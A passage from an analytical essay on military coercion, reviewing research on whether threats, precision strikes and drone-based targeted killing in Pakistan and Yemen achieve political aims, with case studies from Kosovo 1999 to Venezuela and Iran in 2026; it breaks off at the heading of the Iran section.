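Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* attributes many refusals to the demands themselves. It lists 30 crises between 1950 and 2011 in which the United States threatened or used force against a much weaker state. In seven, the United States used force to take what it wanted. In the other 23 it tried coercion, and about half of these attempts failed. Threats without force failed in 13 of 19 cases. Haun's doctoral thesis, *On Death Ground* (2010), found that coercion succeeded slightly more often in a wider set of cases, in just over half of 116 crises between great powers and weak states since 1918.

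Haun argues that no threat is likely to persuade a government to agree to its own destruction while it can still resist. Giving up part of the homeland or accepting a new ruler would end its control over its own affairs. A smaller concession can also bring down a regime by making it look weak and prompting a coup or revolt. In 1991 Saddam Hussein was willing to withdraw from Kuwait over three weeks but refused to do so in 48 hours, which would have meant a humiliating retreat without his heavy weapons.

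Strong states make such demands because they would gain so much from war. Suppose a strong state would win a war with probability 0.9, and the target's regime would fall if it gave up more than 0.8 of the stake. If the strong state's losses from war equal 0.2 of the stake, fighting is worth 0.7 to it, so both sides can accept a concession between 0.7 and 0.8. If those losses fall to 0.02, fighting is worth 0.88, and no concession the regime could survive will satisfy the strong state. The lower losses have then ruled out a peaceful settlement, even though each side knows exactly what the other would lose.

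This example requires force that can win the war outright. An attacker whose air strikes cannot overthrow the government has a reason to settle for less. Machines that could capture a capital would make Haun's problem more serious than drones do.

### Removing the ruler

Challengers demanded a change of leadership or regime in 23 of Sechser's 210 cases. Horowitz and Reiter found that such demands make success less likely, as one would expect if Haun is right. With precise weapons, the attacker can try to kill a ruler who refuses such a demand.

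In 1996 Pape thought that leaders were too hard to find. He knew of only one case in which military forces had assassinated an important enemy leader in wartime, the killing of the Japanese admiral Isoroku Yamamoto in 1943, and it did not affect the outcome of the war. In 1991 the coalition attacked 44 leadership sites and 156 command sites in Iraq without bringing down Saddam Hussein. Leaders have since become easier to find. Israel killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day of the 2026 war, but by Jackson's account in July the regime had survived and made no major concessions on its nuclear programme.

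Pape's other objections to decapitation apply however accurate the strikes are. A leader is seldom the only person who wants a war, so a successor may continue it. The successor is also hard to predict. In the late 1970s, the most detailed study of the Soviet succession hardly mentioned the three men who led the country after Leonid Brezhnev.

Coups need support from at least part of the army, and officers rarely try to overthrow a government during a war until it is clearly losing, because they don't want to be blamed for the defeat. Foreign backing helps mainly where the regime already depends on the foreign power, so a coup backed by the attacker is least likely to succeed in a weak state that is hostile to it.

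Jackson reviews five earlier attempts to change regimes in the Middle East, including the Suez crisis of 1956, Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982 and the removal of Saddam Hussein. He considers all five long-term failures, although the 1953 coup in Iran arguably succeeded for about 25 years by installing a friendly government. Because he chose cases that involved the same misjudgements as the 2026 war, they can show how such operations go wrong but not how often.

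### Concessions that leave no record

Studies of strikes and crises can miss the easiest successes. A government that expects to lose may give in after a private demand, or before anyone makes one. Sechser warns that two widely used conflict datasets may leave out threats that worked immediately, because they include only disputes in which someone took military action or war became more likely. Pfundstein Chamberlain and Haun both used one of these datasets. Only 117 of its 435 crises match cases in Sechser's data, so it probably lacks many of his 210 threats.

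Suppose a strong state makes demands in 100 disputes. Sixty targets concede at once, and strikes then force 10 of the other 40 to concede. A study of strikes would report a success rate of 25 per cent, although the demands succeeded 70 per cent of the time. The 70 per cent figure is the right guide for a president deciding whether to make a threat, and the 25 per cent figure for one deciding whether to bomb a target that has already refused.

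Nobody knows how many quiet concessions there have been, but we can calculate how many would change the results. Fifteen more successes would raise Horowitz and Reiter's rate from 36 to 50 per cent, and 36 more would raise Sechser's from 41 to 50 per cent. Researchers could easily have missed that many over eight decades. Sechser's rate would reach 75 per cent only if he had missed 282 successful threats, which is more than all the threats he found, successful or not. He is unlikely to have missed that many explicit demands, but governments could plausibly have made that many concessions before receiving one. Quiet concessions could not raise Zenko's political success rate, because he measured what operations achieved after they began.

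Some recorded failures were also not real attempts at coercion. Haun points out that a government may issue demands while its troops are still on their way, or to justify a war it has already chosen. In early 1991 the first President Bush thought the worst outcome would be for Saddam to comply and keep his army intact. Sechser keeps insincere threats in his data because the target often can't recognise them at the time. Removing them would raise the success rate.

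Selection can also make force look more effective than it is. Governments avoid making threats they expect to fail, so the hardest targets may be missing from the record too. When force is easier to use, governments are less selective, so the interventions that precise autonomous force adds would succeed less often than past ones did, unless they came with smaller demands.

### Whether precision has improved political results

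Precision has clearly improved military results, but these studies show little sign that it has improved political ones. *Compellence* (Dziubinski 2004) found that success in compelling other states fell quickly after the Second World War and stayed low until 2001, while attempts continued at their historical rate. The fall came decades before guided bombs were common, so precision can't have caused it, but success did not recover when they arrived. In Sechser's count of American threats, the success rate was about the same after the Cold War as during it. However, there were 11 threats in one period and eight in the other, so only a very large change would have been detectable.

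American demands may also have become more ambitious. In five of Haun's 12 coercion cases since the Cold War, the United States abandoned coercion and resorted to brute force. If better weapons lead governments to ask for more, threats could fail as often as before but bring larger gains when they succeed. Sechser's data distinguish demands for territory, policy changes, reparations and new leaders, but don't measure how much the target would have had to give up.

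## What targeted killing did to violence and public opinion

Governments use targeted killing to make an armed group less able to fight, which can work even if the group never gives in. Researchers therefore judge it mainly by the attacks that follow. Most of their evidence comes from the American drone campaign in Pakistan's Federally Administered Tribal Areas, a mountainous region on the Afghan border with about three million people and little government presence. The main targets there were al-Qaeda, the Pakistani Taliban and the Haqqani Network, an ally of the Afghan Taliban. There are no confirmed conventional American air strikes in Pakistan, so the effect of drones is easier to isolate there than in Afghanistan.

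### How killing can reduce or increase violence

Strikes can disrupt an armed group by killing people whose skills and contacts are hard to replace and by frightening the survivors. Fighters who think a drone may be overhead avoid meetings, travel less and stop using phones. In a letter captured after his death, Osama bin Laden advised his men to move to Kunar, an Afghan province where mountains and trees would hide them from aircraft.

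Strikes can also provoke violence. Comrades of the dead may attack for revenge or to show that the group is still strong. Civilian deaths may bring in angry recruits. Rivals for a dead leader's position may fight each other, and a group that can no longer manage large attacks may carry out more small ones.

In *The Wane of Command*, Rigterink (2020) examines the possibility that killing a leader removes a restraint on the fighters. Experienced leaders often know that massacring civilians makes a group lose public support. Al-Qaeda's leaders repeatedly told their affiliates to kill fewer Muslim civilians, and the Iraqi branch ignored orders to stop beheadings. A leader who wants obedience has to send orders and punish people who disobey, and both make him easier to find. After a leader is killed, his successor may therefore prefer to hide and let the fighters do as they like. This reduced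 communication disrupts the group's planning, but it can also make the group more violent.

Rigterink uses "backlash" only for recruitment after civilian deaths, but violence that follows from a loss of control is just as much a harm caused by the strike.

### Attacks near the strikes

Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, found that attacks on civilians and other non-combatants fell in the district where a strike took place. They compared weeks with and without strikes in each of the region's seven districts from January 2007 to September 2011. They estimate that a strike lowered the average number of attacks per district per week from 0.88 to 0.68, and the number of people killed or wounded from 2.77 to 1.73. Their standard errors imply a reduction of about 0.1 to 0.3 attacks and about 0.2 to 1.8 casualties.

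Militants did not seem to be moving their attacks elsewhere. Attacks also decreased within 25 kilometres of the struck district, and Johnston and Sarbahi found no significant increase at any distance up to 150 kilometres. But they found no consistent effect after the week of the strike and suggest that the United States would have to keep up pressure on militants for drones to work.

Johnston and Sarbahi treat the exact week of a strike as largely random, because it depended on cloud cover, whether an armed drone was free and the work schedules of the officials who had to approve it. This is plausible but not certain. Mahmood and Jetter (2019), in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, point out that militants who are reorganising carry out fewer attacks and move around more, which makes them easier to hit. Weeks with strikes would then be calmer even if the strikes had no effect. Weekly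 totals also don't show whether an attack came before or after a strike in the same week.

Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore found a larger effect in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (2019), which studies the whole drone programme instead of single strikes. They compared areas where Pakistan let American drones fly with areas where it did not. The programme was associated with 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month. In the year before it began, the affected area had about 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month, so attacks fell by roughly half. This comparison removes trends common to both areas, but an army offensive in only one of them could still distort the result.

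The strikes did too little damage to explain such a large fall, and Mir and Moore attribute much of it to fear. Mir reports in *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited* that after the United States expanded its surveillance in 2008, al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban lost bases, suffered desertions and broke into factions. Leaders and ordinary fighters suspected one another of spying for the drones. These effects seem to have lasted until 2014. If fear caused most of the fall, the number of people killed is a poor measure of what a campaign achieves, and a government could get much of the benefit by keeping drones in the air and striking rarely, though the threat would fade if it never struck.

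### Attacks across Pakistan

A study of one region can miss an attack that a strike provokes in a distant city, so Mahmood and Jetter (2023), in *Gone with the wind*, looked at attacks anywhere in Pakistan after each of 420 strikes between 2006 and 2016. The CIA may strike when it expects an attack, so simply comparing days with and without strikes could mislead. They used the wind at Miran Shah, a town in the tribal areas, to get around this problem. Drones fly less well in strong winds, so there were fewer strikes on windy days. The wind there has no obvious influence on what a bomber in Karachi does the following week. If more attacks follow calm days than windy ones, drone strikes are the likely reason.

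By this method, each strike led to an estimated 2.93 additional attacks over the following seven days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.9. Mahmood and Jetter conclude that drone strikes caused up to 19 per cent of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan in those years and more than 3,000 deaths. *Killing to Multiply*, their summary for the Pakistani university LUMS, gives a lower share of attacks, 10.7 to 12.5 per cent. An ordinary comparison that ignored the wind had found no relationship between strikes and later attacks.

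The result depends on differences between years. Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, reproduced every figure and confirmed the main finding in three of four further tests. In the fourth, they compared windy days with calm days from the same year only, and the link between wind and strikes disappeared. The F-statistic, which measures how well wind predicts strikes, fell from 19 to about 1, and values below 10 are usually considered too weak. The estimated effect changed from 2.93 more attacks to 3.7 fewer, with a standard error of 5.1, which is too imprecise to show whether attacks rose or fell.

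Wind seemed to predict strikes largely because the years of heavy bombing happened to be less windy. Those years also differed in other ways, including the Pakistani army's operations and the Taliban's strength. Strikes may still have provoked attacks, but the wind data can't be used to establish that they did.

A working paper from Royal Holloway, *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, uses cloud, rain and the closure of a drone base instead of wind. It finds that strikes in North Waziristan caused a large short-run increase in suicide attacks across Pakistan. This result makes a nationwide backlash more plausible, but the weather data would need to pass the same test.

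### When a leader dies

Rigterink compares what armed groups do after a strike kills their leader with what they do after a strike misses him. She began with reports of 443 strikes from 2004 to 2015, 137 of which reportedly targeted a leader. But American officials have an incentive to exaggerate the importance of people they have killed, so she checked the names against profiles of militant groups that Stanford University compiles independently of the strikes. Only 45 strikes had targeted someone Stanford recognised as a leader, and 15 of those killed him.

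The misses seem to have been mostly luck. In some cases the leader had just left or had not yet arrived. In others he survived his wounds, or turned up alive after newspapers had reported his death. The groups whose leaders survived therefore show what would probably have happened in the other groups if their leaders had lived.

Rigterink compared the change in a group's attacks after its leader was killed with the change in groups whose leaders had escaped, so that a general rise in violence would not count as an effect of the killing. The comparison covered 13 groups and adjusted for each group's usual level of violence and for other strikes on the group. It also adjusted for the month, because strikes that killed leaders became more common over time. She found no sign that the groups' attacks were already following different trends in the six months before each strike.

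Compared with groups whose leader survived an attempt, groups that lost a leader carried out 48 per cent more attacks in the second month, 70 per cent more in the third and 53 per cent more in the sixth. Groups whose leader survived averaged 7 attacks a month. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 17 to 148 per cent for the third month. In the other three months the difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared after the seventh.

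The largest doubt concerns al-Qaeda, the target of six of the 15 successful strikes. Its core organisation carried out only 30 attacks in the period, while its branches in Iraq and the Arabian Peninsula carried out more than 1,500. The effect disappears when Rigterink excludes every branch except the one in the Indian subcontinent. The increase also took place outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. A new leader may well have less authority over distant branches, as she argues, but those branches were also fighting their own wars, and six deaths are too few to rule out coincidence.

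The kinds of attack that increased after a leader's death give some support to the idea that groups lost control of their fighters. Groups attacked more civilians and left more attacks unclaimed, as one would expect if fighters were acting without permission. Infighting and first attacks by small affiliated groups also became more common, a sign of splintering. But claimed attacks and attacks on soldiers increased too, which revenge or a show of strength would explain at least as well as lost control.

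Johnston and Sarbahi found that killing a leader reduced attacks by more than an ordinary strike did. This is compatible with Rigterink's result because they measured attacks in the same district and week as the strike, whereas the increase in attacks she found begins in the second month and happens mostly abroad.

Studies of "decapitation" cover many more groups and longer periods. Johnston and Sarbahi report that Bryan Price found that groups that lose their leader end sooner, whereas Jenna Jordan found that decapitation rarely makes a group collapse and can be counterproductive against large, old or religious groups. Johnston and Sarbahi object that Jordan studied only groups that had lost a leader, so she had no others to compare them with.

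Price and Jordan could also both be right. If losing a leader raised a group's chance of collapsing within a year from 2 to 4 per cent, the risk would double, but 96 out of 100 groups would still survive the year. A government that wants an organisation gone within a decade may value that increase, though any particular killing would be unlikely to bring the group down.

Research on Israel's killings of Palestinian militants is also divided. According to Rigterink, Jaeger and Paserman (2009) found that the killings reduced the number or intensity of attacks, while Hafez and Hatfield (2006) and Kaplan, Mintz and Mishal (2006) found no effect or a harmful one. An earlier article by Jaeger and Paserman found that past Israeli operations did not help to predict Palestinian attacks. One case from Price's work supports the argument about control. When a leader of Hamas, the Palestinian armed group,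 went to prison, there were fewer checks on who could carry out suicide bombings, and attacks increased. Revenge for a death can't explain the increase, because the leader was still alive.

### Whether strikes brought in recruits

Interviews in Pakistan do not support the best-known argument against drone strikes, that they create more militants than they kill. Aqil Shah, who interviewed people there for an article in *International Security*, concluded that there was "no evidence of a significant impact" on recruitment, either locally or nationally (quoted in a review by Butt, 2019). The surviving members of al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban whom Mir interviewed complained of desertions and too few men, and they distrusted new recruits, who might be spies.

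Interviews can miss people who joined and died, and former fighters may not know why others enlisted. Johnston and Sarbahi had no data on recruitment. They add that someone angry enough to join must also consider the risk of dying in the next strike. Anger could therefore increase without producing many more fighters in the tribal areas, where drones were overhead. Acting on the same anger would be less risky in Karachi or New York, and interviews in the tribal areas provide little evidence about those places.

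Rigterink found that terrorist attacks did not increase after strikes that killed many civilians, or killed only civilians, and in some comparisons they fell. She does not conclude that killing civilians reduces terrorism, because in some of these comparisons the trends already differed before the strikes.

### Why careful studies disagree

The main studies of Pakistan reach opposite conclusions partly because they answer different questions.

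| Study | What it compares | Attacks it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi | Weeks with and without a strike | Same district, same week | 0.2 fewer |
| Mir and Moore | Areas with and without drone flights | Area under the programme, monthly | 9 to 13 fewer |
| Mahmood and Jetter | Calm and windy days | All of Pakistan, following week | 2.9 more per strike |
| Rigterink | Leader killed and leader missed | Same group worldwide, six months | 48 to 70% more in three of the six months |

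A strike could reduce attacks in Waziristan but increase them in Karachi. Johnston and Sarbahi found no shift of violence within 150 kilometres, so any increase would have to occur further away or come from people who were never in the tribal areas.

The comparison group matters even more, because Rigterink compares two situations in which the United States is already hunting a group's leaders. As she acknowledges, her result therefore can't show what would happen without drones. Suppose a group would carry out 20 attacks a month if nobody pursued it, 10 if it lived in fear of drones, and 15 after its leader's death. Each successful strike on a leader would increase attacks by half, but the campaign as a whole would still have reduced them. Mir and Moore measure something closer to the effect of the whole campaign. If both results are right, surveillance and fear reduce violence, and killing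 leaders reverses part of that reduction.

The measured effect can also depend on whether a study counts deaths or attacks. Johnston and Sarbahi found that casualties fell proportionally more than attacks. Mahmood and Jetter found that attacks increased for 70 days after a strike, but deaths clearly increased for only six. Rigterink found little change in the number of victims per attack, so if attacks rose, the number of victims would rise by roughly the same proportion.

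Evidence from other countries is inconclusive. Jaeger and Siddique (2011), in *Are Drone Strikes Effective in Afghanistan and Pakistan*, found a significant effect on Taliban and al-Qaeda violence in Pakistan from 2007 to 2010 but none in Afghanistan, where drones were a small part of a large war. The literature survey in *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records* (Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues, 2025) lists a study of eighteen countries by Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022), which looks beyond the American campaigns, among the works that found no significant backlash. But countries differ in many more ways than weeks or districts do, so it is harder to attribute differences between them to drones.

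The evidence for local disruption is stronger than the evidence for backlash. Two different study designs and Mir's interviews support the finding of disruption, whereas Mahmood and Jetter's result depends on differences between years and Rigterink's depends on al-Qaeda's branches. But local studies could not have detected most of the backlash that critics expect, so their results don't rule it out.

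This pattern makes it easier for a government to keep striking. The benefit comes within days in the place officials are watching, and it soon fades, which gives them a reason to strike again. Any backlash comes later and elsewhere, and mostly harms people other than the government's own citizens. Only about one in 75 of the attacks in Rigterink's data had an American victim. In economists' models, the government's operations push attacks towards easier targets abroad, and the government does not fully take that harm into account.

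### Civilian harm

Nobody knows how many civilians the strikes killed. Peter Bergen and Katherine Tiedemann's widely cited estimate is that civilians made up 32 per cent of the casualties in Pakistan from 2004 to 2010. Rigterink gives reasons why this and other estimates could be too low or too high. American officials tended to assume that any man of fighting age was a militant. Armed groups often sealed off the site of a strike, so independent witnesses could not check who had died. Pakistani newspapers commonly printed high civilian death tolls without evidence.

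Even a single source can give a wide range for civilian casualties. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's low and high estimates average 0.9 and 2.4 in months when a strike killed a militant leader, and 4.6 and 7.5 in months when the strike missed the leader. Strikes that missed may have harmed more civilians, which would make sense if the weapon accurately hit a house the leader had already left, but the sample is too small to be sure.

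In Yemen, the civilian death toll depends on who counts as a militant. Bertolotti and colleagues cite figures of at least 375 strikes by 2023, which killed 91 high-value targets and 1,300 to 1,700 other people, or 14 to 19 others for each high-value target. They also cite an estimate of 72 civilian deaths over a decade, which would mean that nearly all the others were fighters. If a tenth of those presumed fighters were civilians, the civilian toll would roughly triple.

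From 2008 the United States carried out "signature strikes" in Pakistan, in which it attacked men who behaved like militants without knowing who they were. *Double Standards* (2021) describes Obama's near-certainty rule of 2013 as a response to international and non-governmental organisations that had criticised civilian deaths. Such criticism can therefore restrain an attacker, at least when its leaders care about it.

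Strikes also harm people they do not hit. Bertolotti and colleagues used records of 12 billion calls and texts to track Yemenis who were within 15 miles of 74 strikes between 2010 and 2012. On the day of a strike, these people travelled 24 per cent further than usual. About 4,500 phone users left the area for at least a day, and more than 1,000 were still away a month later. Only about half of Yemen's adults were customers of the phone company, so the real number was probably higher. People fled even when no civilian had died, but more fled when one had. Precision limits the area of the blast, but strikes evidently still frighten people outside it, as they did the militants who stayed off the roads in Waziristan.

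### Opinion and consent

People who lived near the strikes in Pakistan were often less hostile to them than people elsewhere. In *Drone Blowback in Pakistan is a Myth. Here's Why*, Shah (2016) reports that most of his respondents in the tribal areas supported the strikes. An article in War on the Rocks, based on interviews in all seven tribal districts, found some sympathy for al-Qaeda among poorer families and supporters of religious parties. But the Pakistani Taliban was widely hated for its brutality, and this hatred led people to support drones.

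Neither set of interviews was a random sample, and people who live among armed men and informers may not say what they think. Johnston and Sarbahi cite national surveys that link the drones' unpopularity to anti-American feeling. The interviews and surveys are compatible, because a resident of Waziristan could compare the drones with the Taliban or an army offensive, while someone in Lahore was more likely to think of a foreign power killing Pakistanis.

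Mahmood and Jetter report that strikes led to more anti-American protests, angrier newspaper articles and more online searches for terms such as "jihad" and "Taliban video". The newspaper's coverage of drones also became more positive in some respects, so it seems to have become polarised. These findings depend on the same wind data as their estimates of attacks and share the same weakness. People may also search for Taliban videos out of curiosity or fear. The phone records from Yemen show what people did after a strike but not whom they blamed.

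The host government's consent gives the attacker information and can make strikes more acceptable to the public. In Pakistan, the United States got much more help with information than with public acceptance. Pakistani intelligence secretly helped the CIA find targets, as Mir describes, but officials denied this in public. After a January 2006 strike meant to kill al-Qaeda's deputy leader, a foreign ministry official said it had probably come from across the Afghan border. Pakistan withdrew its consent in 2013. Mahmood and Jetter suggest that people react more strongly when a foreign state violates their country's sovereignty than when their own army attacks. If so, secret consent gives the attacker intelligence without reducing public resentment.

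Mir considers a local partner's help essential. His article *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness* (2018) argues that success depends on how well the attacker and its local partner know the population and how fast they act on what they learn. Mir reports that American forces struggled in Yemen until 2013. In those years, the United States did not keep drones over the areas it struck, the Yemeni government had little capacity to help, and the targeting rules were strict. Pakistan's army could also occupy ground that the militants had lost, which a weaker partner may be unable to do. Strikes may therefore achieve the least in the weakest states, where an intervening power meets the least resistance.

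### When the target is a government

None of these studies measures whether killing people makes a government concede. Governments are also easier to find than militant groups but harder to deplete. Ministries and bases have known addresses, so the attacker needs less local intelligence than it did in Waziristan. But al-Qaeda probably had only a few hundred members in Pakistan, while an army has tens of thousands, with deputies trained to take over. The host government will not secretly help an attack on itself, though its domestic enemies might.

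A state can also strike back openly. It can launch missiles from its territory, send its army against the intervener's bases or partners, and perhaps call on allies to supply or defend it. Such retaliation comes quickly and falls on the intervener, so the intervener's leaders are more likely to consider it in advance than they are to consider attacks on Pakistani markets. Local support for the strikes is also less predictable. Many people in the tribal areas preferred the drones to the Taliban, and citizens of a hated dictatorship might react similarly, but others may rally to a government they dislike when foreigners attack it.

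Fear and loss of control probably do carry over. Officials who expect to die if they use a phone or hold a meeting will govern and command badly. This helps an attacker that wants to defeat an army, but it can hinder one that wants a concession, because a ruler in hiding may be unable to consult his colleagues or order his forces to stop. In November 2013 an American drone killed Hakimullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, who was reportedly ready for peace talks. His group split over whether to negotiate, and its attacks rose sharply. An attacker that kills a government's leaders one after another could face the same problem, because their successors may lack the authority to make and enforce an agreement.

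## Five campaigns from Kosovo to Iran

Studies of many cases can estimate how often force works, but they show little about how leaders decided to use it or what happened afterwards. Five campaigns between 1999 and 2026 provide some of that detail. The United States led or jointly led all of them, each against an opponent that could not defeat American forces. Four relied on air power, and the fifth was a commando raid with heavy air support.

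### Kosovo, 1999

In March 1999 Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milošević, refused to sign an agreement that would have given the province of Kosovo self-government, removed most Yugoslav forces and let in NATO troops. His forces were attacking ethnic Albanian rebels and civilians there. When NATO began bombing on 24 March, President Clinton said he did not intend to send ground troops to fight. The lower risk of an air-only campaign mattered to Congress. On 28 April the House of Representatives split 213 to 213 on a resolution supporting the air campaign. The same day it voted 249 to 180 to deny money for ground troops unless Congress approved them first.

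NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, and none of its personnel died in combat. Yugoslav gunners shot down two American jets, but rescuers recovered both pilots. About a third of NATO's bombs and missiles were guided, and it used unarmed drones to search for targets. The Yugoslav army scattered and hid, and NATO aircraft, which flew high to stay safe, did limited damage to it. NATO's review after the war credited its pilots with 93 hits on tanks, but investigators on the ground could confirm only 26 destroyed.

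During the bombing, Yugoslav forces drove about 850,000 Albanians out of Kosovo and killed thousands. Their offensive had begun before the bombing, so NATO did not cause all of this, but its aircraft could not stop it. NATO's own strikes killed about 500 civilians, by Human Rights Watch's count. On 7 May, guided bombs accurately hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which American intelligence officers had mistaken for an arms agency, and killed three Chinese journalists.

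Milošević gave in in early June. His forces left Kosovo, about 50,000 NATO-led troops began to move in, and most of the refugees went home within weeks. When he gave in, NATO was bombing power stations and bridges, Russia had stopped backing him, Albanian rebels were attacking from the border, and allied governments were discussing an invasion. These pressures all grew in the same weeks, so it is hard to tell how much the bombing contributed to his decision.

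NATO had also dropped earlier terms that would have given its troops free movement throughout Yugoslavia and provided for a settlement after three years that took account of what Kosovo's people wanted. Milošević could therefore give up control of Kosovo and stay in office, which fits Haun's argument that governments concede only what they can survive. He lost power in October 2000, after an election defeat and mass protests. NATO still has troops in Kosovo.

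### Libya, 2011

In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces were closing in on Benghazi, the centre of a revolt against his rule in Libya. The United States, France, Britain and their partners started bombing his forces under a UN resolution to protect civilians, and President Obama ruled out ground troops. No government was proposing to send an army instead, so without the option of an air campaign they would probably not have used force at all.

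Drones did not make the Libyan campaign acceptable. Crewed jets did most of the bombing, and Libya's air defences were so weak that no allied airman died in combat. Armed American Predators joined in April and carried out about 145 strikes, a small part of a campaign in which NATO flew some 9,700 strike missions.

The aim soon grew. In April, Obama and the leaders of Britain and France wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power. The African Union announced that Gaddafi had accepted its ceasefire plan, but the rebels rejected any plan that left him in place. They took Tripoli in August with NATO aircraft overhead. On 20 October a Predator and a French jet attacked Gaddafi's convoy outside Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him.

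The campaign cost the United States about $1.1 billion. UN investigators confirmed 60 civilian deaths in the strikes they examined. The later harm was much greater and fell mainly on Libyans and their neighbours. Militias kept their weapons, fighters took some of them to Mali, and a second civil war began in 2014. Attackers also killed the US ambassador and three other Americans in Benghazi in September 2012, and in 2016 American aircraft bombed Sirte again, this time to drive out Islamic State.

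A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the government had acted on poor intelligence and without a plan for Libya after Gaddafi. Low expected losses may have contributed to the lack of a plan, because a government that sends no troops does not have to plan an occupation.

### Yemen, 2025

The Houthis, an armed movement that rules Yemen's capital and most of the country's people, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in November 2023, which they said was in support of the Palestinians in Gaza. Strikes under President Biden did not stop the attacks. On 15 March 2025 President Trump ordered a heavier campaign to end them.

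Officials' reasoning is unusually well documented because the national security adviser accidentally added a journalist to their group chat. In the published messages, they worried about leaks, oil prices and whether European countries, which depended more on the route, were benefiting without contributing. They hardly mentioned danger to American forces. We would expect this if low risk had removed a restraint, but also if casualties had never been the main objection.

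American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Yemen in 52 days and spent over $1 billion in roughly the first month. No American service members died in combat. The Houthis shot down seven Reaper drones, worth about $30 million each, and two crewed jets fell into the sea in accidents aboard an aircraft carrier. The New York Times reported that Houthi air defences had also nearly hit several F-16s and an F-35, which made American deaths a real possibility, and that Trump had grown impatient for results. Risk to crews may therefore have helped end the campaign, although it had not prevented it. The strikes killed at least 224 civilians, according to Airwars.

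Under a truce that Oman announced on 6 May, the United States stopped bombing and the Houthis agreed not to attack American ships. The truce did not protect Israel or other countries' shipping, and in July the Houthis sank two Greek-operated merchant ships. The Houthis had attacked no merchant ships between January's ceasefire in Gaza and the start of the bombing, so Trump's partial success mostly restored the situation that existed before the bombing.

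The campaign did not disarm the Houthis. In autumn 2026 they repeatedly attacked Saudi military sites, oil infrastructure and transport facilities, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). These attacks were part of renewed fighting with Saudi-backed Yemeni forces, so they were not simply revenge for the 2025 campaign.

### Venezuela, January 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro and his wife in Caracas and took them to a warship. Planning had begun months earlier, and the operation lasted about two and a half hours. Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* (2026) reports that 150 aircraft took part and that special forces had trained on a replica of Maduro's compound. Aircraft bombed air defences across northern Venezuela while the army's Delta Force attacked the compound with FBI personnel who were to make the arrest.

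Between 57 and 81 people died: 32 Cuban military and security personnel, two civilians, and 23 to 47 members of Venezuela's forces. Seven American soldiers were injured, and none died.

Trump regarded the raid as risky. He told the New York Times days later that failure could have doomed his presidency, and he recalled President Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages, according to Iran International's *Trump says he could have faced Carter's fate if Venezuela attack failed* (2026). A missile could have killed Maduro, but arresting him required people on the ground. Because Trump accepted a risk that remote force would have spared him, the raid is weak evidence that low expected losses lead to intervention.

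The United States took Maduro by brute force and then coerced the leaders who remained. Trump said a second wave of attacks was ready and warned other Venezuelan leaders that he was willing to come after them, according to The Boston Globe's *Inside the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026). Vice-president Delcy Rodríguez denounced the "kidnapping" but became acting president on 5 January. Venezuela did not retaliate militarily, and her government released 621 political prisoners by 8 March, passed an amnesty and opened the oil industry to private companies.

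Washington claims control over Venezuela's finances and foreign policy. It has collected more than $13 billion from sales of Venezuelan oil and decides when Rodríguez's government gets the money. Tarre (2026), in *Venezuela's Best Chance for Democracy*, attributed Washington's leverage to this control of oil and to the credible threat of more force. He thought this leverage was enough to bring about a democratic transition if the Trump administration chose to use it for that.

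By November the transition had not happened and Venezuela still had no election date. In April, Chatham House's *Democratic elections in Venezuela won't happen overnight* (2026) observed that Washington and Caracas had both avoided committing to one. In late October, after the opposition leader María Corina Machado returned from exile, La República's *El líder venezolano se compromete a celebrar elecciones mientras Machado ejerce presión* (2026) described growing pressure for a vote. Rodríguez promised one under a renewed electoral authority but set no date, according to Martinez (2026) in *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*.

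### From Caracas to Tehran

Eight weeks after the raid, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Success in Venezuela probably encouraged Trump, though it did not start the push for war. The most direct evidence is a Wall Street Journal account carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. After a February briefing from Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, Trump told his advisers to look at how quickly they had "won" in Venezuela. *I think we have to do it*, the Catalan newspaper Ara's summary of the New York Times account, also describes him as emboldened by the raid. It adds that he played down warnings about weapons stocks and the difficulty of keeping the Strait of Hormuz open.

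Once the war had begun, Trump used Venezuela as a model for ending it. On 1 March he called the outcome there "the perfect scenario", in which "everybody's kept their job except for two people" (IANS, 2026). Four days later he said that he had to be involved in choosing Iran's next leader, "like with Delcy in Venezuela" (Gambrell, Rising and colleagues, 2026, *Trump says ‘I have to be involved’ in choosing next Iran leader*). He could have been justifying a decision he had made for other reasons, so these remarks are weaker evidence than what he told advisers before the war.

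The war also had causes that predated the raid. The United States had already bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Netanyahu had pressed for a major American assault for months before visiting the White House on 11 February, according to The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026). In December, before Maduro's capture, he had asked Trump to approve Israeli strikes on Iran's missile sites. The Nightly's *All the President's men* notes that he got much more, a full partner in a war to topple Iran's leaders.

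Venezuela may therefore have affected the size of the war more than the decision to use force. It could have done this even if the cost of force, C, stayed the same. If Trump's estimate of q, the chance of a favourable new government, rose from 20 to 40 per cent, his threshold C/q would have halved. But other things also changed between December and February. Iran's government massacred thousands of protesters, and the United States assembled its largest force in the region since 2003. The published accounts can't show what Trump would have decided if the raid had failed.

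### The war on Iran

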